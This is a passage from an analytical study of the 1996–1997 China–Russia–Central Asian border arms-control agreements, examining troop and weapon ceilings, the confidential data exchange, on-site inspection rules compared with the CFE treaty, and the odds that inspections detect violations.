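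Both accounts could be true. In the 1990s many Russian divisions had far fewer soldiers than their authorised strength, because the army could not find or pay enough of them. The tables for the annual data exchange seem to require a unit's authorised strength, not the number of people serving in it. If the parties also apply the ceilings to authorised strength, Russia could have been over the limit even though it had fewer soldiers serving than the limit allowed, and it could have made much of its 15 percent cut by abolishing empty posts.

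The mixture of weapons and troops also suggests that the negotiators started from what Russia had. Ceilings of 434 helicopters and 5,890 armoured vehicles are unlikely to have come from an estimate of how much force a good neighbour needs. In the east, the ceilings allow one active tank for every 35 soldiers in the ground forces. A full-strength tank division has about that ratio, but an army that also includes infantry, artillery and supply units would normally have far fewer tanks. The ratio would fit half-empty Russian divisions that had kept all their equipment, but not the Chinese army of the time, which had far more soldiers per tank. China in 1997 almost certainly had fewer combat helicopters nationwide than the agreement permits it to keep near the border.

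This is hard to check against independent estimates, because the usual published estimates from the 1990s are for whole military districts and do not show how many troops were within 100 kilometres of the border. The Far Eastern district included Sakhalin and Kamchatka, and the Chinese districts reached deep into the interior. FAS gives no percentage for a Chinese reduction, and Russian critics assumed that China would not make one.

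Russia would probably have cut its forces anyway. FAS notes that Russia intended to make the border reductions over two years as part of a general reform of its armed forces. In July 1997, three months after the signing, Yeltsin ordered the armed forces cut from about 1.7 million people to 1.2 million by the start of 1999. This cut was much deeper than 15 percent and was made for financial reasons. That September, China announced its own cut of half a million soldiers. Neither plan depended on the border agreement, though the agreement may have made it easier to make some of the cuts in the Far East.

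The stronger argument for the ceilings is that they prevented increases. RFE/RL (1997) reported that Yeltsin's February letters to the Central Asian leaders had stressed an existing understanding not to deploy additional forces along the border. The ceilings put numbers on that understanding and let each side check them. In 2025 the Russian embassy in Kyrgyzstan said that troop levels remained below the limits, according to Central Asian Light's *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting*. The parties have therefore probably had little reason to cheat on the totals for nearly three decades. This makes their compliance weaker evidence, because it does not show what a government would do if a ceiling prevented it from doing something it badly wanted to do.

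### Equal limits on unequal ground

The sharpest criticism in Moscow was that the 100-kilometre zone, though equal on the map, would in practice remove Russian troops without affecting Chinese ones. Aleksandr Chudodeyev made this argument in the newspaper Segodnya on 25 April 1997, the day after the signing, according to a summary by the Nautilus Institute. He reported that the defence minister, Igor Rodionov, had long been the most bitter opponent of what he called a unilateral withdrawal. The Kremlin overruled Rodionov, in Chudodeyev's view because it regarded NATO as the main adversary. Yeltsin said that the two defence ministers had become stuck, so "we put them aside and solved the disputed issues ourselves."

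The geography in this argument is correct. Nearly everything Russia would have to defend in the south of its Far East is in the zone. The land behind it is mostly forest and mountains, with few roads and little housing, so Russian troops who moved back would have had to build their own barracks. China, by contrast, has cities, railways and barracks just outside the zone on its side. A division in Mudanjiang, for example, is only about 120 kilometres from Russia but does not count towards the Chinese ceiling.

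The same ceiling restricts Russia more than China, because it covers most of the force with which Russia would defend the region but only the part of China's force that China chooses to station near the border. China can keep as many more divisions as it likes a short distance back. The difference is clearer with aircraft. Chudodeyev complained the same week that Russia was selling China licences to build Su-27 fighters while reducing its own troops. China had bought a licence for 200 of them in 1996. An Su-27 has a range of many hundreds of kilometres, so China could base one well outside the zone, where it would not count towards the limit of 290, and still reach Khabarovsk.

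But the critics were wrong that Russia had agreed to remove its army from the strip. Chudodeyev's article contradicted this claim by also complaining that Russia could keep only 120,000 troops in the border areas, which is the eastern ceiling rounded up. The agreement also let Russia keep 3,810 tanks there. The high ceilings, set at about the level of the Russian force, let Russia avoid the pullback that China had apparently proposed in 1996. China accepted the right to keep an equal force but had no evident wish to use it.

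Russia also received concessions that China did not. Two Russian cities are closed to inspectors, and the exclusion of naval forces protects a Russian fleet based in the zone, where China had no comparable fleet. Leaving out nuclear forces preserved a large Russian advantage, since China could not match them. These concessions partly compensated Russia for the zone's asymmetry, though they did not remove it.

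In the articles that the Nautilus Institute summarised, the defenders of the summit did not make these points. Two writers in Nezavisimaya Gazeta attributed the criticism of the joint declaration issued that week to pro-American politicians, which did not answer Rodionov. Ilya Bulavinov of Kommersant made a better argument, although he was writing about arms sales. He conceded that Russia might be arming a potential adversary but argued that friendship with China was still more useful than hostility. The same reasoning applies to the ceilings. Accepting an equal zone would have been foolish if the Russian government expected war with China, but if it expected a long peace and was about to shrink its army anyway, it gave up little and gained a legal limit on how many Chinese troops could be stationed at the river.

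That limit has probably become more valuable to Russia. In 1997 China was the poorer military power and kept its troops back from the border by choice. It has since become much richer than Russia, and since 2022 Russia has sent a large part of its Far Eastern army to fight in Ukraine. China could now fill its side of the zone far more easily than Russia could, but the ceiling would limit it to 119,400 troops in the east, not counting border troops and temporary increases. The ceiling would not stop China from massing any number of divisions around Mudanjiang and Jiamusi.

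## What the parties tell each other and keep from everyone else

A limit of 3,810 tanks is of little use to a neighbour that does not know how many tanks there are. Both agreements therefore require the two sides to exchange figures on their forces in the border zone every year and to keep those figures secret. The ceilings are public, but outsiders do not know how close either army comes to them.

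### When the figures are due

Each side had 60 days from an agreement's entry into force to send its first figures, which described its forces on the day the agreement took effect. After that, under the text that Qin and colleagues circulated, each side must send figures by 15 December each year for its forces as of the following 1 January. The protocol on information, one of four attached to the 1997 agreement, sets the same dates, so one set of tables can presumably serve both agreements. The Vienna Document 1994 also used this timetable.

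The two sides exchange the figures about two weeks before the date they describe, so the figures are current when the year begins but out of date by autumn. The protocol seems to deal with this through the Joint Control Group, the body of diplomats and officers that oversees both agreements. At each meeting, the two sides apparently tell each other what has changed in their units and weapons since the last one. The group had held its 50th meeting by June 2026, according to PLA Daily (2026), the Chinese army's newspaper, or nearly two a year. If a division moved into the zone in January, the other side should therefore learn of it within months, which narrows the gap that the 1996 rules left for permanent moves.

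A side that temporarily exceeds its troop ceiling must also report how many extra troops it has, why, and for how long. Each side is responsible for the accuracy of its own figures, and the other side may ask it to explain them.

### From categories to individual units

The annex to the 1996 agreement, which Wacker reprints, requires each party to report the authorised strength of its ground forces, air force, air-defence aviation and border troops in the zone, excluding the border guards who staff the crossing points. Each party must also report the number of weapons of each type that the 1997 agreement later capped, and the number of reconnaissance and electronic-warfare aircraft. The annex refers to two tables for the format, but Wacker's study does not include them, so it is unclear whether the 1996 agreement alone required a state to list every regiment or only report totals.

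Under the annex, each side measured the zone from where it thought the border lay. This was a sensible way to start exchanging data before the border talks had finished, but it could have left the two sides with slightly different zones. The 1997 agreement replaced this method with lines on agreed maps.

The 1997 protocol is much more detailed. The translation on zakonpravo.kz is rough here too, but the headings of the protocol's five tables are mostly clear. The tables cover every regiment, separate battalion, air squadron and larger unit in the zone, along with depots, the places where each side scraps surplus weapons, and the sites that inspectors may visit.

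Suppose Russia has a 900th Motor Rifle Brigade (an invented unit) in a town 60 kilometres from the Ussuri. It has 4,000 authorised posts, 40 tanks, 120 armoured vehicles and 54 large artillery pieces. A nearby depot holds 60 more tanks, and the brigade is about to scrap ten old tanks. Russia's tables would contain roughly the following.

| Table | What Russia enters | What China can do with it |
|---|---|---|
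| 1. Organisation | The brigade's registration number, its name and the headquarters above it | Work out the chain of command in the zone |
| 2. Strength and weapons | The town and its coordinates, 4,000 posts, 40 tanks, 120 armoured vehicles, 54 artillery pieces | Add the brigade to the totals for active units |
| 3. Depots | The depot's number, name and coordinates, and 60 tanks of a stated type | Add the stored tanks to the separate total for storage |
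| 4. Reduction sites | The name and coordinates of the scrapyard, and ten tanks of a stated type | Know where the tanks should disappear |
| 5. Sites open to inspection | The brigade again, with its weapons by type and the border crossing that inspectors must use | Choose the brigade for a visit |

The fourth table mattered most during the first 24 months, when both sides had to cut their forces to the ceilings. The other tables stay useful after that. If Russia moves ten tanks from the brigade to the depot, the total in Table 2 falls by ten and the total in Table 3 rises by ten. China needs both totals because active and stored tanks have separate limits. If the following December's tables list 5,200 posts for the brigade, or a newer type of tank, China can see that Russia is strengthening it.

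The coordinates are probably more useful than the totals. A satellite photograph of 40 tanks beside a forest road does not prove much if nobody knows where the tanks should be. Once Russia has given China a list of places, China can ask it to explain any tanks seen elsewhere. Russia can still lie, but the lie has to be consistent with all the tables, last year's figures, and what Chinese inspectors see when they visit.

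The lists seem to include units with few or none of the weapons that the ceilings limit. In 2026 Chinese inspectors visited an air-defence missile brigade in Birobidzhan, according to PLA Daily, while Joint Party inspectors visited a group of Chinese patrol boats. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, reported that in September they visited the offices and storerooms of a military subdistrict in the Chinese city of Jixi. Both sides presumably list such units because their personnel count towards the troop ceiling.

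The clause on the special districts around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok is garbled, so it is unclear whether the data exchange covers the units there. If it does, China receives figures for both cities in Table 2, but those units cannot appear in Table 5 because inspectors may not visit them.

### What the tables leave out

The invented brigade has 4,000 posts but might have only 2,600 soldiers, and the figure reported in the tables is the number of posts. The war in Ukraine has made this old weakness worse, because a brigade that has sent most of its soldiers to the front could still appear in the December tables at full strength. Inspectors can find out more, since officers at the site tell them how many people are present, at least on the Chinese side.

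The tables also show little about whether the brigade could fight. They do not cover its fuel, ammunition or training, or how many of its 40 tanks work. They leave out several kinds of equipment too, such as anti-tank missiles and pontoon bridges. The bridges matter because the border follows large rivers, and an army cannot take many tanks across the Amur without them. The definition of a combat aircraft does not mention a pilot, so it may cover large armed drones, but the negotiators of the 1990s were almost certainly not thinking of small ones.

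A much larger omission is everything outside the zone, including any Chinese divisions just behind it. The tables also leave out the forces that the agreements exempt, such as Russia's Pacific Fleet.

The border agreements don't require either side to share information on its military budget or longer-term defence planning, which the Vienna Document 1994 did require. If China decided to double its tank force in the zone over three years, while staying under the ceiling, Russia would learn of the increase one update at a time. The exchange gives each side a good picture of what is normal near the border, which makes unusual activity easier to recognise, but it is a poor guide to what either army could do in a war.

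### The duty of secrecy

Under the 1996 agreement, neither side may "divulge, publish or give this information to a third party" without the other's consent. The rule covers the annual figures and anything else a side receives while carrying out the agreement. It continues to apply if the agreement ends, with no stated time limit. The 1997 agreement appears to repeat these provisions and to require written consent. Its protocol on inspections has a similar rule for what inspectors learn.

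The duty to keep the information secret has to outlast the agreement because barracks and depots stay in the same place for decades. Without this clause, China would have had to consider in 1999 that a future Russian government might leave the agreement and hand twenty years of Chinese tables to the United States. A government hostile enough to do that might not care about its old promises either. The better protection is probably that each side holds the other's tables, so a leak by one would give the other a reason to leak too.

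The 1996 text extends the duty of secrecy beyond "termination", but it does not mention the withdrawal of a single state. If Kyrgyzstan withdrew, it could argue that it no longer had to keep China's figures secret, though China would surely disagree.

The Joint Party counts as one side, so its four members are presumably not third parties to each other. Tajikistan could then see China's figures for the Russian border without asking Beijing, though it may not do so in practice. The four have a separate protocol on working together to carry out both agreements, and the Russian government approved changes to it in *On the signing of the protocol* (2017). Uzbekistan and India are third parties, even though they belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

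Read literally, the rule would stop Russia from publishing its own figures once it had given them to China. In practice the governments seem more relaxed about small details. In August 2026 the press service of Russia's Eastern Military District announced that Chinese inspectors had visited a rocket artillery unit in the Primorye region, according to Sputnik. PLA Daily then named what was apparently the same unit, the 338th brigade. A unit's name is among the first things in the tables, so either Russia had agreed to its publication or nobody minded, since the brigade's existence was no secret. The public did not learn how many rocket launchers the brigade had.

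### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Secrecy makes disclosure less risky. A public list of Chinese barracks, with coordinates, would have been as useful to the United States or Taiwan as to Russia. Under the agreements, China gives the list only to neighbours that could already have found many of the barracks themselves, and it receives the same kind of list in return. Secrecy also makes mistakes easier to correct. If a clerk leaves out a depot, the other side can ask about it and receive a new table without either government having to explain itself in public.

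It is hard to prove that China would have refused to exchange data without the secrecy rule, because no public record shows who asked for it. There is some indirect evidence, however. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, Russia declared its tanks and artillery to some thirty governments, and research institutes regularly printed the totals. Since Russia had tolerated that in Europe, China was probably the side that cared more about secrecy. (Russia may still have welcomed it, given the state of its army.)

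Because of this secrecy, outsiders have to take the parties' word for their compliance. Four years after the second signing, Wacker wrote that little was known about how the states were carrying out the agreements. Outsiders now know far more about the inspection visits, but hardly anything more about the forces. The two sides conduct eight inspections a year, according to China Military Online's *China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan co-organize first round of border disarmament compliance* (2026), and they announce the results without numbers. In June 2026 PLA Daily reported that the weapons, authorised strength and locations of the brigade in Birobidzhan all met the requirements of the agreement. In September it used almost exactly the same sentence about the 338th. Those three items correspond to the columns of Table 2, so the sentence indicates what inspectors compare, but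 not what they found.

Independent journalists cannot add much. Shi's (2026) South China Morning Post article on the Chinese team's June visit, *Chinese military team inspects Russia bases as Putin hails ‘natural allies’*, relied on the Russian state agency Tass for the purpose of the visit. When the Russian embassy said in 2025 that troop levels were below the limits, it also gave no figure. Such reports are good evidence that the inspections take place but weaker evidence of compliance, because both governments like to present the agreements as a success and neither has much reason to announce a problem.

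The parties could reduce this drawback by publishing one total for each type of weapon, as happened in Europe, and keeping the names and coordinates secret. Outsiders could then compare the totals with the ceilings and, roughly, with satellite photographs. But even totals might embarrass one of the governments. A low Russian tank total would show how much of the Far Eastern army had gone to Ukraine, and a high Chinese total would alarm people in Khabarovsk.

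The secrecy rule also restricts what a party can do about a violation. If the Russian tables showed 500 tanks over the limit, China could complain through diplomats or at the Joint Control Group, or leave the agreement. But even after leaving, it could not put pressure on Moscow by publishing the tables unless Moscow consented. China might also decide that good relations with Russia mattered more than 500 tanks and say nothing, which would look the same to outsiders as full compliance.

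## How an inspection works

The December tables are unverified until someone visits to check them. Under the 1996 agreement, a visit required an invitation, according to UN Peacemaker's *Agreement between Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and China on Confidence Building*. The 1997 agreement added a limited right to inspect, with few visits and long notice. One of the four protocols sets out the procedure for a visit almost hour by hour.

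The negotiators borrowed heavily from the inspection rules of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which FAS's *Protocol on Inspection* reproduces in full. The matching clauses help clarify the translation on zakonpravo.kz where it is unclear.

### From notice to signed report

Suppose China wants to inspect the 900th Motor Rifle Brigade, the invented Russian unit with 40 tanks. China's inspectors must come from a list that Russia already has. Each side may list up to 100 people, with their passport numbers and dates and places of birth, and may revise the list once a year. The other side has 30 days to strike out any name, and the side that sent the list seems to have no right to object. Russia can therefore exclude a Chinese officer it believes is a spy without proving it. The four states of the Joint Party presumably share one list.

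China must give Russia at least ten days' notice, in Chinese and through diplomatic channels. If it wants its team to arrive on 11 September, it must send the notice by 1 September. The notice includes the border crossing, the arrival time, the inspectors' names and the brigade's registration number, so the brigade can know about the inspection ten days ahead. Russia has three days to reply.

The team has at most seven members. They cross at a point that Russia's tables link to the brigade, where a Russian escort team meets them and checks their equipment. They may bring maps, binoculars, cameras, voice recorders, tape measures, torches, compasses and laptops. The escorts may hold back any equipment that can do more than the inspection requires. If the team is more than three hours late, the inspection seems to lapse, at least if China has not warned Russia.

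Russia chooses the route and has 12 hours to get the team to the brigade, or 18 if the terrain is difficult. Russia appears to pay for everything inside its territory, including food, lodging and medical care, while China pays for the journey to the border. The inspectors have most diplomatic immunities, so the Russian police are not allowed to arrest them or seize their notes.

At the brigade, the escorts take the team to a briefing room and hand over a diagram of the site with its scale, coordinates and the exact boundary of the brigade's area. The briefing lasts up to an hour and covers safety rules, transport and the location of the weapons. Officers must also explain any difference between what is there and what the latest tables list. If the tables list 40 tanks and only 34 are there, the Russians must account for the other six during the briefing.

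The team may then spend up to 24 hours at the site. The inspectors count the weapons and check their types with the help of reference photographs, which the two sides exchanged when the agreement took effect. The photographs must show each type of weapon from three directions, in black and white, on a print of 13 by 18 centimetres with a scale marked in half-metres.

The inspection covers only the brigade's own area. The nearby depot with 60 stored tanks is a separate declared site, so the team can't search it without using another inspection. If the brigade has parked ten of its own tanks there, the escorts apparently must take the inspectors to see those ten.

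Before leaving, the team writes a report with the times of its arrival and departure, the number and type of weapons it saw, and the personnel present. The report also includes any questions the two teams could not settle, along with any photographs. The escorts have two hours to add written comments. Both team leaders sign two copies, apparently in Russian and Chinese, and each side keeps one. The inspection is not complete until they have signed. The Chinese team then leaves through the same crossing it entered by.

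Recent visits appear to have exceeded these limits. PLA Daily reported that each side sent nine people in the first round of 2026 and that the Joint Party's team spent three days inspecting a Chinese patrol-boat unit. The Russian military television channel Zvezda also reported a three-day Chinese visit to the Primorye region, from 26 to 28 August. The parties may have changed the rules, which the agreement lets them do by mutual consent. Alternatively, the nine people may include interpreters, and the three days may include travel and receptions.

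### Declared sites, suspicious areas and scrapyards

The visit to the brigade is an inspection of a declared site, one of the units and depots that the tables list as open to inspection. A battalion stationed ten kilometres or more from the rest of its brigade counts as a separate site. The host may not refuse inspectors entry to a declared site, and may delay them only for force majeure, an event outside its control such as a flood.

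The two sides' inspectors began with different jobs. The protocol on reductions lists the types of weapons each side had in the zone. The Joint Party's list includes five families of tanks, from the light PT-76 to the T-80. China's list appears to contain no tanks, tactical missiles or combat helicopters, only some armoured vehicles, old artillery and J-6 fighters. If the list is complete, Chinese inspectors went to Russia to count tanks, while the Joint Party's inspectors went to China to confirm that there were none. The second job is easier. Each side has to tell the other when it brings a new type of weapon into the zone, so even one tank in a Chinese garage would have stood out at once. The list also supports the complaint in the Russian press that the Chinese army was already outside the strip.

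Inspections on request cover places that are not on the list. Suppose a Chinese satellite photographs what look like tanks in a forest clearing where Russia has declared nothing. China must first ask Russia to explain, and Russia has seven days to answer. If the answer does not remove the doubt, China may send a team to the area. Its notice of the inspection must give the coordinates of at least four points on the area's boundary. The area may cover no more than 16 square kilometres, with no two points more than six kilometres apart.

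The main weakness is the wait, which lasts 17 days if Russia takes the full seven days to answer and China waits for the answer before giving its ten days' notice. A tank battalion can leave a forest in one night. The inspectors might still find tracks, fuel stains and cleared parking places, and China could keep photographing the clearing in the meantime. A team visiting several places on one trip must start with the inspection on request, so that the host gains no further time while the team is elsewhere.

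A side may request one of these inspections only to settle a doubt about compliance, not as a pretext for looking at something else, but the request may concern a unit that has none of the weapons under the ceilings. The clauses on these inspections do not appear to give the host a right to refuse, but they also lack the firm ban on refusal that protects inspections of declared sites. A host that wanted to keep inspectors out would probably exploit the lack of a ban.

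Inspections of reduction sites mattered mainly during the 24 months of reductions. A side that planned to scrap weapons had to give 45 days' notice of the place, the dates, the number of weapons and the units they came from. Inspectors could arrive at any time during the work. They recorded each tank's factory serial number before it was cut up and checked for the same number on the wreckage. The host also kept a register of serial numbers at the site, which inspectors could see. Without these checks, a government could have shown inspectors the same scrapped tank twice, or scrapped a worn-out tank from outside the zone in place of a good one.

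### What the host may keep out of sight

Inspectors may enter the places where the host keeps weapons subject to the ceilings and get close enough to confirm their number and type. They have no right to learn how thick a tank's armour is or how its sights work. The host may cover sensitive equipment and restrict access to any building, area or object it declares a sensitive point, though it should declare as few of these as possible.

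The rule on doors is cruder and probably more useful. The host may keep inspectors out of any room that people can enter only through a door no more than two metres wide. A tank is more than three metres wide, so it could not be in such a room. The host may also refuse to open containers that measure less than two metres. This lets it protect offices, radio rooms and filing cabinets without arguing about what is inside. The rule works less well for artillery, because the D-30, a howitzer on the Joint Party's list, is a little under two metres wide and lower than that when folded for towing.

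Escorts who refuse access to a place must declare whether it contains any weapons subject to the ceilings and, if so, how many and of what type. The European rules also require the escorts to display the weapons or otherwise satisfy the inspectors that there are no more than the declared number. The border protocol does not appear to include this duty, so a Chinese team refused access to a locked shed might have to accept a Russian officer's word and record its doubt in the report.

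Inspectors may take photographs for two purposes. They may record covered weapons standing in the open, apparently only where there are at least 50 of them, and they may document a question that the two teams could not resolve. The escorts seem to decide where the photographer stands. For the first purpose the protocol allows a 35-millimetre film camera or a video camera, and for the second an instant camera, which gives both teams the same picture on the spot. (It was 1997. Presumably the parties have since found a way to permit digital cameras.)

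The largest exclusion is the special districts around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok. The main agreement and the protocol on the zone both seem to rule out on-site inspection there. They certainly rule out routine visits, but it is unclear whether they rule out inspections on request, because the clauses on these inspections, in the translation on zakonpravo.kz, mention the districts as if China could ask to inspect them.

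That is most likely a translation error, with "including" in place of "excluding". The European rules exclude the sites of routine inspections from the areas open to inspection on suspicion, and it would make sense for the border negotiators to have done the same with declared sites. If they did, they excluded the special districts too, because the same clauses treat both alike. Taking "including" literally would also contradict the ban in the main agreement. China therefore probably has no right to inspect anything in either city, even if it has a photograph of 1,000 tanks there. Only the Russian or Chinese text could settle this.

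### How many visits a year

During the reductions, each side could make up to three inspections a year in each of the eastern and western sections. Since then, the limit has been two a year in each section. Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan count as one side and share a quota, so Kyrgyzstan cannot decide alone to send a team to China. It has to agree with the other three on how to use the two western inspections. At least 30 days apparently must pass between inspections in the same section. The protocol also appears to rule out inspections at night, on days off and on public holidays.

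The text is less clear about how many sites one inspection covers. One clause seems to allow up to three. Another, which has a counterpart in the main agreement, counts each site as a separate inspection. Under the first clause alone, a side could visit six sites a year in each section, and under the second only two. The clauses are compatible if the first refers to a whole trip. A team could then visit up to three sites before going home, and each would count as one inspection. During the reductions, when the quota was three, a single trip to three sites could have used all of it.

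The parties' behaviour supports the lower number. China Military Online reported that the eight inspections a year come in four rounds. That makes four inspections for each side, two in each section. PLA Daily named only one inspected unit on each side in the June round. Shi reported that the Chinese team visited several facilities that week, but its stops included a memorial, and these trips usually involve tours and social events. Two sites a year in each section is therefore the better reading, although six cannot be ruled out without a reliable text.

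Inspections on request come out of the same quota, so a side that uses both of its eastern inspections on routine visits has none left if something suspicious appears. Sputnik reported that the Chinese leg of the last round of 2026 began on 1 September. Once that round was over, each side knew that the other had no right to another inspection until the next year's quota began. More suspicious governments would each have kept one inspection in reserve until December.

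### The European original

The European treaty covered the armies of NATO and the former Soviet bloc. It was signed on 19 November 1990 and entered into force on 9 November 1992, according to the British government's official edition, FCDO's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993). By 1997, Russian officers therefore had several years' experience of its inspections, while Chinese officers had none.

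| Rule | European protocol, 1990 | Border protocol, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the team arrives | 36 hours | 10 days |
| When the host learns which site | 1 to 16 hours after the team arrives | In the notice |
| Routine quota after the reductions | 15 percent of each state's sites a year | Two inspections a year in each section |
| List of inspectors | Up to 400 for each state | Up to 100 for each side |
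| Size of team | Up to nine | Up to seven |
| Time at a declared site | Up to 48 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Area of an inspection on suspicion | Up to 65 square kilometres | Up to 16 square kilometres |
| Right to refuse an inspection on suspicion | Yes | None visible |
| Inspections of reduction sites | Outside the quota | Inside the quota |
| Helicopter flights over the site | Up to one hour, at larger sites | None visible |

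Most of the borrowed provisions protect the host. The rules on two-metre doors, covers and sensitive points, and the restrictions on cameras, are nearly the same in both protocols, but the provisions that help inspectors surprise the host are missing or much weaker.

The length of notice matters most. In Europe, a team that arrived in a country had at least an hour to name a site, and up to 16 hours if its notice had said so. The host then had to bring the team there within nine hours, or 15 in difficult terrain. Every unit within reach had to be ready, and in ordinary terrain the chosen unit had at most nine hours to hide anything. After finishing there, the team could name another site, and it could continue this way for up to ten days. On the Chinese border, the chosen unit has at least 240 hours, and every other unit knows that it doesn't need to prepare.

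The European quota also rose with the number of military sites. A state with 60 sites had to accept nine routine inspections a year, and one with 200 had to accept 30. The border quota stays at two for each section however many sites there are, so a side could reduce the share inspected by spreading the same regiments over more bases. European states also faced inspectors from many countries, since no single country could use more than half of another's quota. Under the border agreements, only China inspects Russia, and only the Joint Party inspects China.

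The border rules are stricter in a few respects. The inspectors' report covers soldiers as well as weapons, while the European form covered only equipment. A side that plans to scrap weapons must announce it 45 days ahead, compared with 15 under the European rules. If it is true that a host may not refuse an inspection on request, the border rules are stricter on this point too. A European host could refuse such a request within two hours if it gave reasonable assurance that the area contained no weapons covered by the treaty. The refused inspection did not count against the quota.

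### The chance of catching a violation

Two visits a year may sound like a token, and a short calculation shows how close to one they are. Suppose one side has N declared sites in a section, m of them are in violation, and the other side visits k of them at random. The chance that inspectors visit at least one site in violation is

P = 1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible choices that miss every violation.

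The number of sites is secret, but if there were 60, the 119,400 troops that each side may keep in the eastern section would average about 2,000 per site, or roughly a regiment. Suppose three of the 60 sites had more tanks than the tables list. Inspectors who chose two sites a year at random would have a 10 percent chance of visiting at least one of the three, because 1,596 of the 1,770 possible pairs include none of them. If each inspection could cover three sites instead of one, the inspectors would visit six a year and the chance would rise to 28 percent.

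| Sites in violation, out of 60 | Two visits a year | Six visits a year | Nine visits a year (European quota) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 10% | 28% | 39% |
| 12 | 36% | 75% | 89% |

These figures are too high in one respect, because they assume that a violation is still there when the inspectors arrive. The host could use the ten days' notice to hide it, and if that worked half the time, the 10 percent would fall to about 5. The calculation also leaves out weapons at undeclared places. The eastern zone on each side could contain about 20,000 areas of 16 square kilometres, so choosing one at random for an inspection on request would be pointless.

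The figures are too low in another way, because inspectors do not have to choose sites at random. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains that the European inspections were meant to work together with the data exchange and with "national technical means", the treaty term for satellites and other intelligence equipment that a state operates by itself. Russia and China can use the same combination. Suppose satellite photographs show unusual activity at six of the 60 sites, and the three in violation are among them. Two visits chosen at random from those six would include at least one of the three 80 percent of the time, so good photographs would raise the chance of detection far more than tripling the quota would.

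### Why so few visits can still deter

The table also shows that large violations are harder to hide than small ones. If a side kept 40 extra tanks at each of twelve sites, it would have 480 undeclared tanks, enough to worry a neighbour, and two random visits would have a 36 percent chance of reaching at least one of those sites. Forty extra tanks at a single site would probably go unnoticed for years, but they would hardly change the balance in a section where each side may have 3,810.

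Violations also have to last to be of much use. If the three sites stayed in violation and the inspectors chose afresh each year, their chance of visiting at least one of the three would rise from 10 percent in one year to 40 percent over five and about 64 percent over ten. A government that considered only the first year might cheat if the loss from being caught were less than ten times the gain. Over five years, a loss of two and a half times the total gain would be enough to deter it. The gain is small in any case, because the ceilings are so high that a side can usually add tanks legally by declaring them.

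Even the long notice has some value for the inspectors. A brigade that had 60 tanks but had declared only 40 would have to move the extra 20 before the team came. The other side would know which ten days to watch, and tanks are easier to photograph on a railway than in a shed. The brigade would also have to explain the empty bays, and probably the extra crews. The inspection is meant to discourage brigades from keeping undeclared tanks by making them hard to hide.

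This kind of deterrence works on a government that wants both a small advantage and good relations with its neighbour. It would do little against a government that had decided to attack, which would expect to lose its neighbour's trust anyway and would need to keep its secret for only a few weeks. Such a government could wait until the neighbour had used its second inspection of the year. It could also turn the inspectors away, but that would be a clear breach and would therefore warn the neighbour.

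## The Joint Control Group and the record since 1999

If inspectors and their hosts disagree, the dispute goes to the Joint Control Group, which consists of diplomats and military specialists from both sides. Neither side can take the dispute to a judge.

### What the group does

The group meets twice a year unless the sides agree otherwise. The translation on zakonpravo.kz is rough on the details, but either side can apparently call an extraordinary session by writing to the other, and the session must open within 15 days. Sessions seem to last up to 15 days, and the sides probably take turns hosting and chairing them. These readings are likely to be right because the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe had a similar body, which also met twice a year and had to open an extra session within 15 days of a request.

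The list of the group's functions is badly garbled, but it appears to include reviewing how the sides carry out the agreement, discussing doubts about compliance, and dealing with problems that arise during inspections. Under other clauses, the group agrees the standard form for inspection reports and considers new methods of scrapping weapons. It can also change the share of surplus weapons that a side may convert to civilian use, which started at 5 percent for tanks and 10 percent for armoured vehicles. The two sides can therefore adjust technical rules without asking five governments to ratify a new treaty.

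Suppose a Chinese team visits the invented 900th Motor Rifle Brigade and counts 46 tanks where the tables list 40. The Russian officers explain that six tanks arrived last week, but the Chinese are not convinced. The team records the question in its report. China can raise it at the next regular session, which may be months away, or call an extraordinary session and discuss it in about two weeks. The Russian delegation might bring a corrected table or the order that moved the tanks. But the protocol does not appear to provide for votes or arbitration, so the group can make a decision only if both sides agree. If Russia only repeated its explanation, China would have to accept it, use up another inspection, or consider leaving the agreement.

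The four states of the Joint Party need a common position before they meet China. Khovar's *Representatives of Tajikistan took part in the 37th session of the Joint* (2017), a report from the Tajik state news agency, shows part of how they reach one. The four held what the agency calls their traditional meeting during the 37th session, which took place in Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan, on 20–24 November 2017. Tajikistan was presiding over the Joint Party at the time, so it signed the protocols, through its embassy in Beijing.

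The presidency presumably rotates, since Tajikistan has held it despite having little military weight. Different states also lead the inspections. In 2026 a Russian lieutenant colonel led the team that visited a Chinese unit near the Russian border, and a Kazakh lieutenant colonel led the one that went to Xinjiang. Russia still has more influence than a rotating presidency would suggest, because it is the only member with forces in the eastern section, where nearly all the permitted weapons are. A small member also has few rights of its own. Each side, rather than each state, has the right to call an extraordinary session, so Kyrgyzstan would presumably have to persuade its three partners first.

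### Term, renewal and exit

The 1997 agreement's initial term ran until 31 December 2020. The agreement renews automatically for five years at a time unless one side notifies the other in writing beforehand that it wants to end it. The FAS summary gives only the 2020 date, which makes the agreement look expired.

The 1997 agreement has almost certainly renewed twice. Neither side seems to have announced a renewal in 2020 or 2025, but they didn't need to, because the agreement renews if both sides stay silent. On 22 April 2026 the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, wrote to the group for the 30th anniversary of the 1996 agreement, saying that China was ready to work with the other four to uphold the spirit of both agreements, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Sends Congratulatory Letter on the 30th Anniversary* (2026). Five weeks later the year's first inspectors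 crossed the border. Only the 1997 agreement gives a right to inspect, so these visits would have had no legal basis if it had lapsed. The current term should end on 31 December 2030.

Automatic renewal probably helped the agreement survive. The first renewal fell during the pandemic and the second during Russia's war in Ukraine, when a vote in five capitals might have invited demands for changes. To end the agreement, China or Russia would have had to send a letter that the other would have taken as hostile.

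Either side can also leave in the middle of a term, with six months' notice under the 1996 agreement. The figure is garbled in the translation of the 1997 agreement but is presumably the same. The departing side apparently does not have to give reasons, whereas the European treaty required a state to explain the extraordinary events that led it to withdraw.

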